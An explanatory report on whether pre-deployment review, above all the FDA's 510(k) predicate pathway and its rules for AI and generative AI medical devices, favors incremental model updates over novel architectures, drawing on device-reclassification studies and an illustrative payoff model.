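# Whether pre-deployment review favors incremental AI model updates over novel architectures

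## Review before release and its effect on what developers build

Pre-deployment review is testing or assessment that a product must pass, or that authorities expect it to pass, before release. Aircraft, medicines and medical devices have undergone it for decades, and governments now apply versions of it to artificial intelligence. Most products are modifications of earlier ones, so a review system needs a rule for how much new evidence a changed product requires. Many systems require fewer tests or documents when a product closely resembles one already reviewed or marketed. This saves developers and reviewers effort, but it also makes a small modification cheaper to bring to market than a new design, which may influence what developers choose to build.

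The strictest form of review is approval regulation, which *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced AI models, defines as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the basis of safety experiments. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft this way, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs and medical devices this way. Other review is voluntary. In August 2026, the White House settled a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced US models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Developers that expect to take part in voluntary tests have much the same reasons to plan around them as developers that are legally required to take part.

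The United States got its drug safety law after a modified version of a widely used drug killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* recounts that doctors were already using sulfanilamide against strep infections in 1937, when Harold Watkins, a chemist at S.E. Massengill, developed a liquid form. The company checked the liquid for flavor, appearance and fragrance and shipped 633 crates. Doctors' experience with sulfanilamide did not protect patients from the ingredient Watkins had added, diethylene glycol, which is a poison. Congress responded in 1938 with a law requiring firms to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

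### Fine-tunes, new versions and novel architectures

An AI model's architecture specifies which operations the model performs on its input, in what order, and where its adjustable numbers, called parameters, are used. Training normally changes the parameters but not the architecture. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers of language models start with an architecture whose parameters have random values. In pre-training, they train the model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The resulting base model is generally not yet suited to practical use. Post-training then uses more specific data to bring out behavior such as following instructions.

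Post-training data is often orders of magnitude smaller than pre-training data and usually covers a narrower subject, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025). The largest of the six open language models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained in an intermediate stage on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Its post-training lasted 13.3 days and included 330 billion tokens of supervised training on demonstrations.

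A small amount of training can still change a model a lot. In post-training, the K2 team trained five specialist copies of its largest model, for domains such as search and tool use, and merged them into one. Extensive training on long tasks made two of the smaller models prone to repetitive loops, which the team had to correct with another short stage of training.

With these stages in view, it is possible to separate three kinds of change:

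- A fine-tune is a model that someone makes by further training an existing model on a smaller set of data. A bank that downloads the 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model and trains it on its own customer-service records has made a fine-tune.
- A new version is a developer's successor to its own model, whatever the size of the change. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which followed GPT-5.4, is a new version.
- A novel architecture is a model whose basic computing structure differs from that of models already reviewed. Mamba, a design that dispenses with the mechanism at the center of most language models, would be a novel architecture to a regulator that had reviewed only conventional ones.

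The version number is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. GPT-5.5 raised the number by only 0.1, but The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* describes a much larger step. OpenAI had fully retrained the base model for the first time since GPT-4.5.

Mamba's design is more novel. Most current language models are Transformers, a design from 2017. A Transformer uses attention, which compares each token with the tokens before it and draws information from the relevant ones. Mamba is a state-space model, which *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes as a fundamentally different approach. A state-space model carries forward an internal state and updates it as each token arrives, so processing time grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Separate sets of numbers control how the old state changes and how the new token enters it. According to *Priming* (2026), the essential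 difference between the two designs is how they store and access past context.

Some models can be classed as both updates and new architectures. Google's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random placeholder tokens and refines the whole block over several passes until readable text appears, rather than writing one token after another (The Decoder, *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*). Yet its developers, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, present it in *DiffusionGemma* as built on the company's existing Gemma 4 family. *Priming* describes hybrid state-space models that start from pre-trained Transformers, so a model can descend from a reviewed one and still have a new architecture. K2-Horizon keeps the Transformer, but one of its six models has a new form of attention. Such overlaps are part of why regulators struggle to define the AI product under review.

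Public documents often do not show how much a new model version differs from the old one. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored developers' pre-training disclosures for 41 model entries against 24 criteria. They compared neighboring releases within ten model families, and the later release scored lower in 11 of 24 comparisons, higher in six and the same in seven. Equal totals could hide changes. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but the later model gained credit on three criteria and lost it on three others. The audit covers only published documents. A regulator with the power to demand records could learn more, but outsiders will often be unable to check whether an update is as small as its developer says.

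### Three separate questions

The claim that review favors incremental updates can mean several things, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same one.

1. Do small changes get lighter review than new designs?
2. If so, do developers respond by choosing small changes?
3. If they do, is that response harmful?

Under current rules and official practice, some products get a lighter review if they resemble existing ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, reports that riskier and more novel products face more tests, while low-risk software and software similar to existing products go through a significantly shorter process. For many medical devices, the legal term for this similarity to an earlier product is "substantial equivalence".

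Evidence about developers' choices is scarcer, and much of it concerns drugs. An analysis from the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, used review times for drugs approved between 1999 and 2005 and found that manufacturers were less likely to develop drugs in disease categories where the FDA takes longer on average. Firms may be avoiding delay, but reviews in a category may also be slow because its drugs are hard to develop or assess. *Improving Regulation for Innovation* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2023) examines a 2015 reform in China that aimed to clear backlogs and shorten waiting times. Applications to begin testing new drugs surged in the categories where approval times improved, but the drugs showed little gain in novelty. Firms seem to respond to the speed of review, but faster review does not by itself get them to try something new.

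*Regulation and Innovation* (Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah, 2025), a literature review commissioned by the British agency Innovate UK, reports more broadly that flexible frameworks tend to encourage radical innovation and rigid ones incremental improvement. This finding should not carry much weight here, because it concerns institutions such as liability law, employment protection and bankruptcy rules, not the testing of individual products, and the review says that research has paid little attention to emerging sectors.

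If review leads developers to choose smaller changes, whether this is harmful depends on what they would have built otherwise. Reviewers have less experience with a new design and may not know how it fails, so extra scrutiny can be justified if novel designs are riskier. In *Regulating the Innovators*, the economist Rogers considers review before sale a compelling approach for high-risk, groundbreaking products, but finds the value of intensive review less clear for lower-risk or mature technologies, where innovation is often incremental. On that view, a good system should scrutinize novel designs more than incremental updates. Objecting to this difference is reasonable where the extra scrutiny is out of proportion to the extra risk, or where reviewers treat a design's unfamiliarity as proof of danger.

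A regulator can also burden new designs unintentionally. *Certified Safe* cites the standard sequence of steps that developers of advanced models follow as a point in favor of approval regulation, because a regulator can map its checks onto those steps. But a design that departs from the sequence would fit those checks less well, and its developer would probably have to spend money and time helping to work out new ones.

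### A simple payoff model

A short calculation shows how a gap in treatment could change what a developer builds. Let the developer's expected payoff from a project be

(1 − chance of refusal) × value − testing cost − monthly loss × months of delay

The numbers below are made up for illustration, and all amounts are in the same arbitrary unit. The value is what the product would earn its developer if approved. The developer pays for testing and delay whether or not the product is approved. The example assumes a monthly loss of 5.

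| Project and treatment | Value | Refusal | Testing cost | Delay in months | Payoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Increment, lighter review | 100 | 2% | 1 | 1 | 92 |
| Novel design, fuller review | 130 | 20% | 10 | 8 | 54 |
| Increment, same review as novel design | 100 | 10% | 10 | 8 | 40 |
| Novel design, same review as increment | 130 | 10% | 10 | 8 | 67 |

An increment worth 100 on the market has a 98% chance of approval under lighter review, so its expected value is 98. Subtracting 1 for testing and 5 for delay leaves 92. A novel design worth 130 has an 80% chance of approval under fuller review, so its expected value is 104. Subtracting 10 for testing and 40 for delay leaves 54. The developer picks the increment, although the novel design is worth 30% more once on the market. When both projects face the same refusal chance, testing cost and delay, the payoffs are 40 for the increment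 and 67 for the novel design, so the developer picks the novel design.

Under the unequal treatment, the novel design would need a value of 177.5 to match the increment. Compared with the increment, it loses 35 more to delay, 24 more to the chance of refusal and 9 more to testing. Cutting its delay to one month and changing nothing else would raise its payoff only to 89, just short of the increment's 92. To remove the developer's preference for the increment, a regulator would have to shorten the delay and also reduce either the testing cost or the chance of refusal.

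The effect also depends on how the regulator equalizes treatment. In the table, equal treatment raises the novel design's payoff by 13 and lowers the increment's by 52, so most of the reversal comes from the increment's lower payoff. The developer's best available payoff falls from 92 to 67, and some developers might respond by building neither product.

The formula covers only the developer's money. If one novel design in five is dangerous, and reviewers refuse exactly those, then the 26 units the developer expects to lose through refusal are the cost of keeping dangerous products off the market. The eight-month delay, however, affects safe designs as well as dangerous ones. It is worth its cost only if reviewers learn something in those months that they could not have learned sooner.

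A large company can withstand an eight-month delay more easily than a new one can. The Ada Lovelace Institute also warns that high compliance costs could limit the number of developers and benefit existing large companies.

### When every release costs the same to review

Review still influences design when every change is reviewed in the same way. Suppose each review costs 5, however much has changed. A developer that releases twelve small updates in a year pays 60, but it pays only 5 if it releases the same improvements together. Uniform review therefore favors bundling changes into large releases, the opposite of the effect in the payoff model.

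Developers lose revenue while updates wait, which limits the bundling. If the twelve updates would have come out at the end of each month, holding them all until December delays the first by eleven months, the second by ten, and so on, for a total of 66 months of lost use. Bundling saves 55 in review costs, so it is profitable when an average update earns less than about 0.83 a month. The incentive is therefore strongest for minor improvements, including small safety fixes that earn the developer nothing directly.

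Ordinary software offers evidence that this happens. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from a research program on how organizations deliver software, reports that heavyweight approval by outside boards or senior managers tends to slow delivery and lead teams to release larger batches less often. Larger batches have a greater effect on the running system, and DORA's data supported the hypothesis that this is associated with more failed changes. DORA found no evidence that more formal external review was associated with fewer failures. These results concern companies' IT services, where a team can usually reverse a bad release. A developer cannot recall a model's parameters after publishing them for anyone to download, so the case for checking before release is stronger for such models than DORA's findings alone would suggest.

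Twelve rounds of further training, released together, may greatly change a model's behavior without changing its architecture. If every release carries the same review burden, the developer has a reason to release less often but no particular reason to try a different architecture. Uniform review also spreads reviewers' attention badly. DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake because people then canngive their time to the changes that need it, and recommends ongoing analysis to identify high-risk changes early for additional scrutiny.

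## How the medical device predicate pathway works

Under US law, the evidence a medical device maker must submit to the FDA depends on how risky the device is and how closely it resembles a device already on sale. Congress set up this arrangement in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, caused serious infections and several deaths. The 1938 drug law had given the FDA no general power to review devices before sale.

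The amendments created three risk classes. Class I is for low-risk devices such as tongue depressors, class II for moderate-risk devices such as infusion pumps, and class III for high-risk devices such as replacement heart valves. Makers of devices in every class must meet general requirements such as reporting injuries and malfunctions, but review before sale depends on the class. Most class I devices need none. Most class II devices need clearance, which is based on a comparison with an existing device. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which is much more demanding. AI devices have mostly fallen into class II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

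Thousands of devices were already on sale when the law took effect on May 28, 1976. Congress let them stay on the market and, by default, placed any new type of device in class III. That rule alone would have given existing makers a large advantage. A hospital could have kept buying an old infusion pump, while a competitor with an identical pump would have had to run clinical trials. Congress therefore let competitors sell a device that was substantially equivalent to one already on the market if they notified the FDA at least 90 days beforehand. Section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires this notice, and the pathway is still called 510(k).

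The first predicates thus qualified by being on sale on a particular date rather than by passing a safety review. Devices cleared by comparison with them could then serve as predicates themselves. A device cleared this year may cite one from 2019, whose maker cited one from 2008, and so on back to a product from before 1976. Researchers have traced recalls along such chains.

### The substantial equivalence test

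The FDA applies the test in a fixed order. In a hypothetical example, a program examines chest X-rays for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) and moves suspicious images to the top of a radiologist's queue. Its maker names an older triage program as the predicate.

1. The intended use must be the same. Both programs reorder a queue for a radiologist who will read every image anyway, so the new one passes. If it told an emergency doctor which patients had a collapsed lung, with no radiologist involved, the FDA would probably find a new intended use. The maker would then need another predicate or another route to market.
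2. The FDA compares technological characteristics, such as materials, energy source, design and software. If they match, the device is substantially equivalent. Here the older program relies on hand-written rules and the new one on a neural network, so the review continues.
3. The FDA asks whether the difference raises different questions of safety or effectiveness. For both programs, reviewers need to know how many collapsed lungs the software misses and how many healthy patients it flags. The neural network may change the answers, but the questions are the same. If the program also wrote advice on treatment, it could invent a finding, a danger that reviewers of the older program never had to consider. The FDA could reject the comparison at this point, however good the test results were.
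4. The FDA examines performance data. It decides whether the maker's test methods are suitable, then whether the results show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. For the triage program, the maker might run a test on stored X-rays that expert radiologists have labeled. Most 510(k) submissions contain no clinical trial.

A maker may not take the intended use of one predicate and the technology of another to get through the test.

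Reviewers judge a new program against an older one. If the older program misses one collapsed lung in ten, a new program that also misses one in ten can be substantially equivalent to it, even if doctors would prefer something better.

A device that uses a new computing method can still be cleared through the 510(k) pathway. Siemens replaced traditional image processing with deep learning to identify bones in its CT software, and the FDA cleared the new version by comparing it with the previous one. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes this case and identifies 13 AI devices whose makers had reported changes to the model's design or architecture. A new purpose or a new kind of danger is more likely than a new architecture to make a device ineligible for the 510(k) pathway.

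### 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval

A maker with no suitable predicate can avoid class III if its device is of low or moderate risk. It must file a De Novo request showing that the device is reasonably safe and effective in its own right, given suitable controls. Congress created this route in 1997, but until 2012 a maker could apply only after the FDA had rejected its 510(k). When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new device category with its own rules, and the device becomes a predicate that competitors can cite.

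High-risk devices go through premarket approval. The maker must provide valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective, which normally includes clinical trials. A comparison with an existing product is not enough.

The fees below come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* and apply from October 1, 2026, to September 30, 2027. The review targets for each route come from RAPath's online guide, *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA VI)*.

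| Route | What the maker must show | Standard fee | Small-business fee | Review target |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a predicate; sometimes clinical data | $28,653 | $7,163 | 90 days |
| De Novo | Reasonable safety and effectiveness without a predicate; often clinical data | $191,020 | $47,755 | 150 days |
| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness of a high-risk device; normally clinical trials | $636,732 | $159,183 | 180 days |

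The standard De Novo fee is about 6.7 times the 510(k) fee, and the premarket approval fee is about 22 times the 510(k) fee. Even the reduced De Novo fee for small companies exceeds the standard 510(k) fee. The first maker in a new category therefore pays the FDA much more than the competitors who later cite its device. For most makers, though, producing the evidence costs far more than the fee.

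Makers wait longer than the targets suggest, because the FDA stops its clock while a maker answers questions. In recent years a 510(k) has typically taken around five months from submission to decision. De Novo requests and premarket approvals have often taken about a year.

Most devices that undergo review go through 510(k), the cheapest route. In 2017 the FDA cleared 3,173 devices this way, or 82% of all the devices it cleared or approved, according to an agency statement reproduced in mctlaw's *FDA Overhauls Medical Device Approval Process*.

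### What clearance establishes

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the US government on health, published a review of the pathway at the FDA's request. Its committee found that Congress had designed 510(k) to establish whether a new device was equivalent to an older one, not whether it was safe and effective. Nobody had systematically assessed the devices on sale in 1976, so equivalence to them could not show that a new device was safe or effective. The committee concluded that the pathway could not become a test of safety and effectiveness while equivalence remained the legal standard, and it recommended replacing the pathway. The committee did not conclude that cleared devices were generally unsafe.

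The FDA kept the pathway. Its reviewers look at performance data, often in detail, as well as at how similar the new device is to the predicate. But the legal test is still whether the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, so clearance offers little reassurance if the predicate itself is poor.

In draft guidance from September 2023, the FDA proposed that makers choose predicates that have performed as expected on the market and have no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. It also favored predicates that had been tested with well-established methods. Under a companion draft, a maker may need clinical data, for example, when laboratory tests cannot evaluate the differences between the new device and its predicate, or when risks in the predicate came to light only after its clearance. Both documents were still drafts in mid-2025. Even final guidance is nonbinding,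 so it would discourage makers from citing a recalled predicate but not forbid it.

### When a cleared device changes

Federal rules require a new 510(k) if a change to a device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use. The manufacturer first decides whether a change meets this standard, and for software it can consult the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017).

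RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, summarized the criteria when the guidance was in draft. The FDA would probably expect a new submission if a change could create or alter a hazardous situation, require a new safeguard, or affect how the device functions clinically. It would usually not expect one for a security patch that affected nothing else, or for a fix that returned the device to its cleared specifications. The maker documents its reasoning internally and releases these changes without a submission. For some other changes to its own device, it can use a Special 510(k), which requires less documentation and gets an FDA review within 30 days, according to *Navigating FDA Device Changes and 510(k) Submissions*, a guide from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics.

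A maker could in principle avoid review by splitting a large change into small ones. This became harder under the draft guidance, because makers were to compare a changed device with the most recently cleared version (Arnold & Porter, *Time for a Reboot*, 2016). Ten unreviewed changes therefore count together. But each new clearance resets the comparison, so changes can still accumulate over a series of clearances, even if the maker submits every one properly.

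#### A retrained X-ray model

An experiment by Wu and colleagues illustrates how performance can change when the maker of a program like the X-ray triage tool retrains it. The researchers trained pneumothorax models on X-rays from three US hospital sites, tested each model at the other two, and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 images from a new site. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1.

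The model trained on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland scored 0.645 on images from Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston. Fine-tuning on Boston images raised that score to 0.883 but lowered the model's score on NIH images from 0.835 to 0.691.

If the maker had only redesigned the login screen, an internal record would probably have been enough. Retraining like this clearly affects clinical function, so the maker would ordinarily need a new 510(k), with its own earlier version as the predicate. If the maker tested at both sites, reviewers could then see both the loss in Maryland and the gain in Boston. They could refuse clearance or ask for a model that worked at both.

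A maker can seek advance authorization for changes to a device by submitting a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FDA defines the plan as covering the intended changes and how the maker will assess them. The plan also describes how the maker will collect data and retrain the model, and includes an assessment of the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can release versions that comply with it without a new submission for each one.

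For the triage program, a plan might allow retraining on up to 5,000 X-rays from each new hospital, provided the new version scores at least 0.85 at that hospital and at least 0.82 on a locked set of images from the original one. (These thresholds are invented.) The Boston version would pass in Boston with 0.883 but fail on the original hospital's images with 0.691, so the maker could not release it everywhere. It could retrain on images from both places and test again. If the plan had provided for versions adapted to single hospitals, the maker might be able to use the retrained model in Boston alone.

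The FDA proposed such plans in 2019 and authorized some as early as 2020, several years before it had formal guidance on them (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in 2022. The current guidance for AI devices dates from August 2025 and includes a flowchart for deciding when a modification still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

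The 2022 law also specifies which version of a device with a plan can serve as a predicate. If a competitor cites such a device, the FDA compares the competitor's product with the version the agency cleared before any changes under the plan, so versions that no reviewer has examined do not become the standard for comparison.

Change control plans work best for changes that a maker can foresee. A maker knows that it will want to retrain on more X-rays, and can say in advance how it will test the result. It is much harder to write a plan for an architecture that nobody has invented yet. The plans therefore reduce the regulatory burden of updates but do little for novel designs, which could widen the gap between the two.

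### Whether the rules froze AI models

The FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most came through the 510(k) pathway, which accounted for 96% of authorizations when the total was a little over 1,200.

Few makers seem to have retrained their models after clearance. Wu and colleagues examined FDA documents for 416 AI devices, covering decisions up to July 2023. They counted a device as updated if its maker had obtained a further clearance for an AI product in the same category, citing its own earlier version as the predicate. By that measure, makers had updated 101 devices at least once, but they reported retraining on new data for only six devices.

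| Reported change | Devices |
|---|---:|
| New or additional prediction task | 55 |
| Change unrelated to the model or its use | 37 |
| Unspecified change to the model | 22 |
| New type of input | 21 |
| New model design or architecture | 13 |
| Retraining on new data | 6 |
| New patient population | 5 |

Some devices appear in more than one row. The figure of six is probably too low, because some of the 22 unspecified changes may have involved retraining. If they all did, the total would be 28, still less than 7% of the 416 devices. The study could not count changes that makers recorded only in their own files, or updates under a change control plan that led to no further clearance. The gap between retraining and other updates is not explained by the fact that many of the devices were new. After adjusting for device age, the researchers estimated that within two years makers update 20% of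 devices but report retraining only 1.4%.

Wu and colleagues describe AI models as "locked" after approval because changing one requires a new submission with most of the original regulatory burden. This is somewhat too strong, since makers can document minor changes internally, but it fits retraining that alters clinical performance. The researchers suspect that makers gain more commercially from adding features than from improving an existing model. For example, the maker of FractureDetect extended its software from wrists to ankles, elbows and other body parts, which gave it something new to offer hospitals, while a better wrist model would have been harder to sell.

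As with uniform review, the cost of a submission gives makers a reason to bundle small improvements with a change that justifies the expense. Wu and colleagues list one clearance for BriefCase, a family of programs that flag urgent scans, as an example of both a larger training dataset and a new desktop application.

The data are consistent with the rules having kept models unchanged, but they do not show how much the rules contributed. Retraining also requires new images, expert labels and computing power, so a maker might have skipped it even if the FDA had required nothing. It would help to compare these models with similar medical software outside the FDA's control, and to count how often makers have retrained models since change control plans became common.

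Freezing a model has a downside for patients. In the pneumothorax experiment, models lost up to 0.18 in AUC when the researchers moved them to another hospital site without retraining. But retraining on images from the new site lowered AUC at the original site by 0.176 on average. A regulator that exempted retraining from all checks would have addressed the loss at the new site but allowed one of about the same size at the original.

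Makers reported a new architecture for more than twice as many devices as they reported retraining. They evidently could get new computing methods through 510(k), at least in products with a familiar purpose. The study does not show how many designs makers never submitted because no predicate existed, and that number matters more for judging the pathway's effect on innovation.

### The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI devices

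Generative AI, which produces new text, images or other material, is harder to fit into this system. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until October 19. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency said that the paper proposes no change in policy and does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

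The agency had little experience with such devices. In June the Congressional Research Service found that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any, and in September MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a possible exception, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in December 2025. According to the paper, the product has a conversational interface built around a fixed protocol. The sources may disagree over whether such a limited use counts. The clearance also suggests that a maker can get new technology through the predicate pathway by confining it to a narrow role in an otherwise conventional device.

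The paper proposes basing evidence requirements on what a device does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. A general cardiovascular risk score would rank lower than advice on whether a patient with chest pain should go to an emergency department. The maker would have to test the finished product, "not the foundation model standing alone" (the general-purpose model on which the product is built). Testing would start with benchmarks, or standard sets of test cases, covering such things as recognizing emergencies, staying within the intended use, and answering consistently when a user rephrases a question. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the device in a hospital without showing staff its output or, for some devices, by conducting a prospective study.

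#### Re-benchmarking

The paper raises the possibility of repeating the benchmarks after release. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) describes periodic re-benchmarking against thresholds specified in advance, and Innolitics quotes the FDA as saying that a modified device could be "re-benchmarked against the same capabilities." The original results would then serve as a fixed baseline. Suppose a device had to recognize 95% of emergencies to reach the market, and later versions scored 94%, 93% and 92%. All three would fail, even though each scored only one point lower than the version before it.

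Repeated testing could also catch changes that nobody made deliberately. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that current quality rules require new verification after a design change, but the performance of a generative AI device may drift without one. A drop in a benchmark score could trigger a review when there is no redesign to report.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a range of options for deliberate changes, from a record in the maker's quality system to authorization before release, with change control plans as one possibility in between. The paper does not specify which option would apply to which changes.

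#### Updates by an outside vendor

Many device makers will build on another company's foundation model, and that company may update the model for reasons unrelated to medicine. The device maker remains responsible for the finished product but may not know that the model has changed. Covington reports that the FDA is asking what contracts and technical controls could help makers detect and respond to such updates. In 2024 a consultant at Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced change. The firm now advises makers to negotiate advance notice and "version pinning," under which the vendor keeps supplying the same version of the model. Pinning preserves the device that the FDA reviewed, but the maker may miss improvements and security fixes.

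The FDA also suggests a voluntary master file, in which a foundation model's developer could confidentially describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with permission. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

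#### Less evidence before release, more afterward

Perhaps the most important question for novel devices is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics supports this exchange, arguing that the cost of premarket evidence can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. The firm has an interest in the outcome because it sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, but its financial point is sound, since companies pay for monitoring when a product is already earning money. The drawback is that a defect may harm patients before monitoring reveals it. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested a similar exchange before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it.

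The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) also objects to sharp category lines. It warns that if a small difference in how a maker describes a device leads to a much heavier burden, makers may design around the boundary instead of the risk. The Chamber represents device makers and wants lighter obligations, but the existing test already creates this kind of incentive, because a maker can avoid the De Novo route by keeping its device within the intended use of a predicate.

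By November the FDA had received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, since the main guidance on AI devices came years after the agency's first discussion paper in 2019. Until then, a company with a moderate-risk generative AI device must find a predicate or file a De Novo request.

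## Whether the predicate pathway steered makers toward small design changes

Critics argue that the 510(k) pathway ties new devices to old ones. *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that makers often avoid the latest technology because using it would threaten a finding of substantial equivalence, and that the resulting devices are less safe and more expensive to make than they need to be.

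Most devices that undergo review go through 510(k), and many differ little from their predecessors. The pathway may not be the reason, because much device innovation consists of engineers and doctors solving practical problems with products they already use, and a lot of it would probably be incremental under any rules. To isolate the effect of review, researchers need to compare similar products that face different review burdens, or one type of product before and after a rule change. Soft contact lenses allow both comparisons. In 1994 the FDA announced that it would move daily-wear lenses from class III to class II, and it left extended-wear lenses in class III. If daily-wear lenses then attracted more new designs than extended-wear lenses did, lighter review is a likely reason.

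### Device types that moved to a lower class

Rogers made such comparisons for 12 device types that the FDA moved from class III to class II on its own initiative. Makers of these devices could then use 510(k) instead of premarket approval. Rogers cites a survey of mostly young companies in which FDA-related costs averaged about $75 million for a premarket approval and $24 million for a 510(k). Companies could not easily predict when the FDA would act. The agency took about ten years to reclassify contact lenses, largely because the evidence it needed was in makers' confidential applications.

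Rogers also studied low-risk device types, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, that the FDA moved from class II to class I. After the move, their makers generally no longer needed any review before sale.

The estimates below compare the reclassified device types with types that had similar records beforehand and never changed class. All figures are yearly averages per device type. A dagger marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

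| Outcome | III to II: before | III to II: change | II to I: before | II to I: change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patent filings | 8.25 | +11.62 | 16.46 | +10.35† |
| New firms patenting | 3.87 | +6.36 | 7.45 | +5.38 |
| Devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.00 | no data | no data |
| Firms making their first FDA submission | 0.07 | +0.42 | no data | no data |
| Reported hospitalizations | 0.25 | +2.97 | 0.14 | −1.77 |
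| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.89† | 0.21 | −0.43† |

After devices moved to class II, patent filings rose by about 140% and device submissions by about 315%. Submissions jumped at once, partly because companies already had products ready or on sale in Europe. Patent filings climbed gradually, which suggests that companies also started new development work. The new patents received more citations from later patents, so companies do not seem to have filed only trivial ones.

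Firms with little or no FDA experience responded most. Across all 12 types, the number of firms making their first FDA submission rose from less than one a year to about six. Submissions from the least experienced firms grew by roughly 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced.

Full review had evidently been suppressing work on these devices. But the growth came as makers gained access to 510(k), so it is hardly evidence that 510(k) discourages new designs. The growth was also in established product types, and Rogers cautions that the estimates concern improvements to existing technologies, not radically new ones.

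The moves to class I test the critics' claim more directly. If the equivalence test had kept designs close to old predicates, removing it should have led to more new designs. Patent filings rose by about 63%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The increase was larger and statistically significant when Rogers used other comparison groups. Patents grew most in topics such as connectors and configurable parts, which Rogers reads as a sign of modular design and cost reduction. These results modestly support the claim, but they come from simple, mature products such as hospital beds, for which makers may have had few radical designs to introduce once the rule changed.

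#### Effects on safety

Rogers's abstract states that severe adverse events do not increase after reclassification. In the detailed results, however, reported hospitalizations rose by about three a year per device type after moves to class II. The estimate was nearly the same against all three comparison groups, but statistically significant against only one. Hospitalizations may have risen because patients were using more of these devices. Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to medical procedures, too few to calculate the harm per use.

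After device types moved from class II to class I, reported harm fell relative to the comparison types. Rogers attributes much of the improvement to lawsuits. Makers of class II devices could cite their compliance with FDA requirements as a defense in court, and they lost that defense when their devices moved to class I. When the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, their makers had no such protection to lose, and Rogers found no detectable change in safety. Lighter review may therefore work less well where injured people have little chance of winning damages.

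Rogers estimates that moving a device type from class III to class II tends to lower the share of serious events among its adverse event reports only if the type has existed for about 30 years or more. The threshold is rough because so few types have been reclassified, but the pattern supports giving younger technologies more scrutiny.

### The wait for the first device of a kind

A novel device can take longer to review even when no device gets an easier review. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern studied devices that went through premarket approval. The first device of a kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer under review than later devices of that kind.

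An earlier version of the study, in Stern's dissertation, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), covers 847 devices whose makers applied between 1977 and 2007. The devices fall into 249 product codes, which the FDA uses to group devices with the same design and function. Stern compared each pioneer with the first competitor to apply after the FDA had approved the pioneer. Only the first device in a code had a significantly longer wait. Among drugs, by contrast, the wait was slightly longer for later entrants than for earlier ones.

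Stern found that the delay was tied more to a new product code than to reviewers' unfamiliarity with a technology. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator in 1984. From 1997 it gave some redesigned models new codes, including models with two electrodes in the heart instead of one. The first devices in those codes also had long waits, although the agency had been reviewing defibrillators for years. In a sample of 183 cardiovascular devices, being first in a product code added 5.3 months to the wait, while being the first device of its general technology added no measurable delay. But that comparison involved only eight technologies, and the estimate for new technologies is too rough to exclude a delay of several months.

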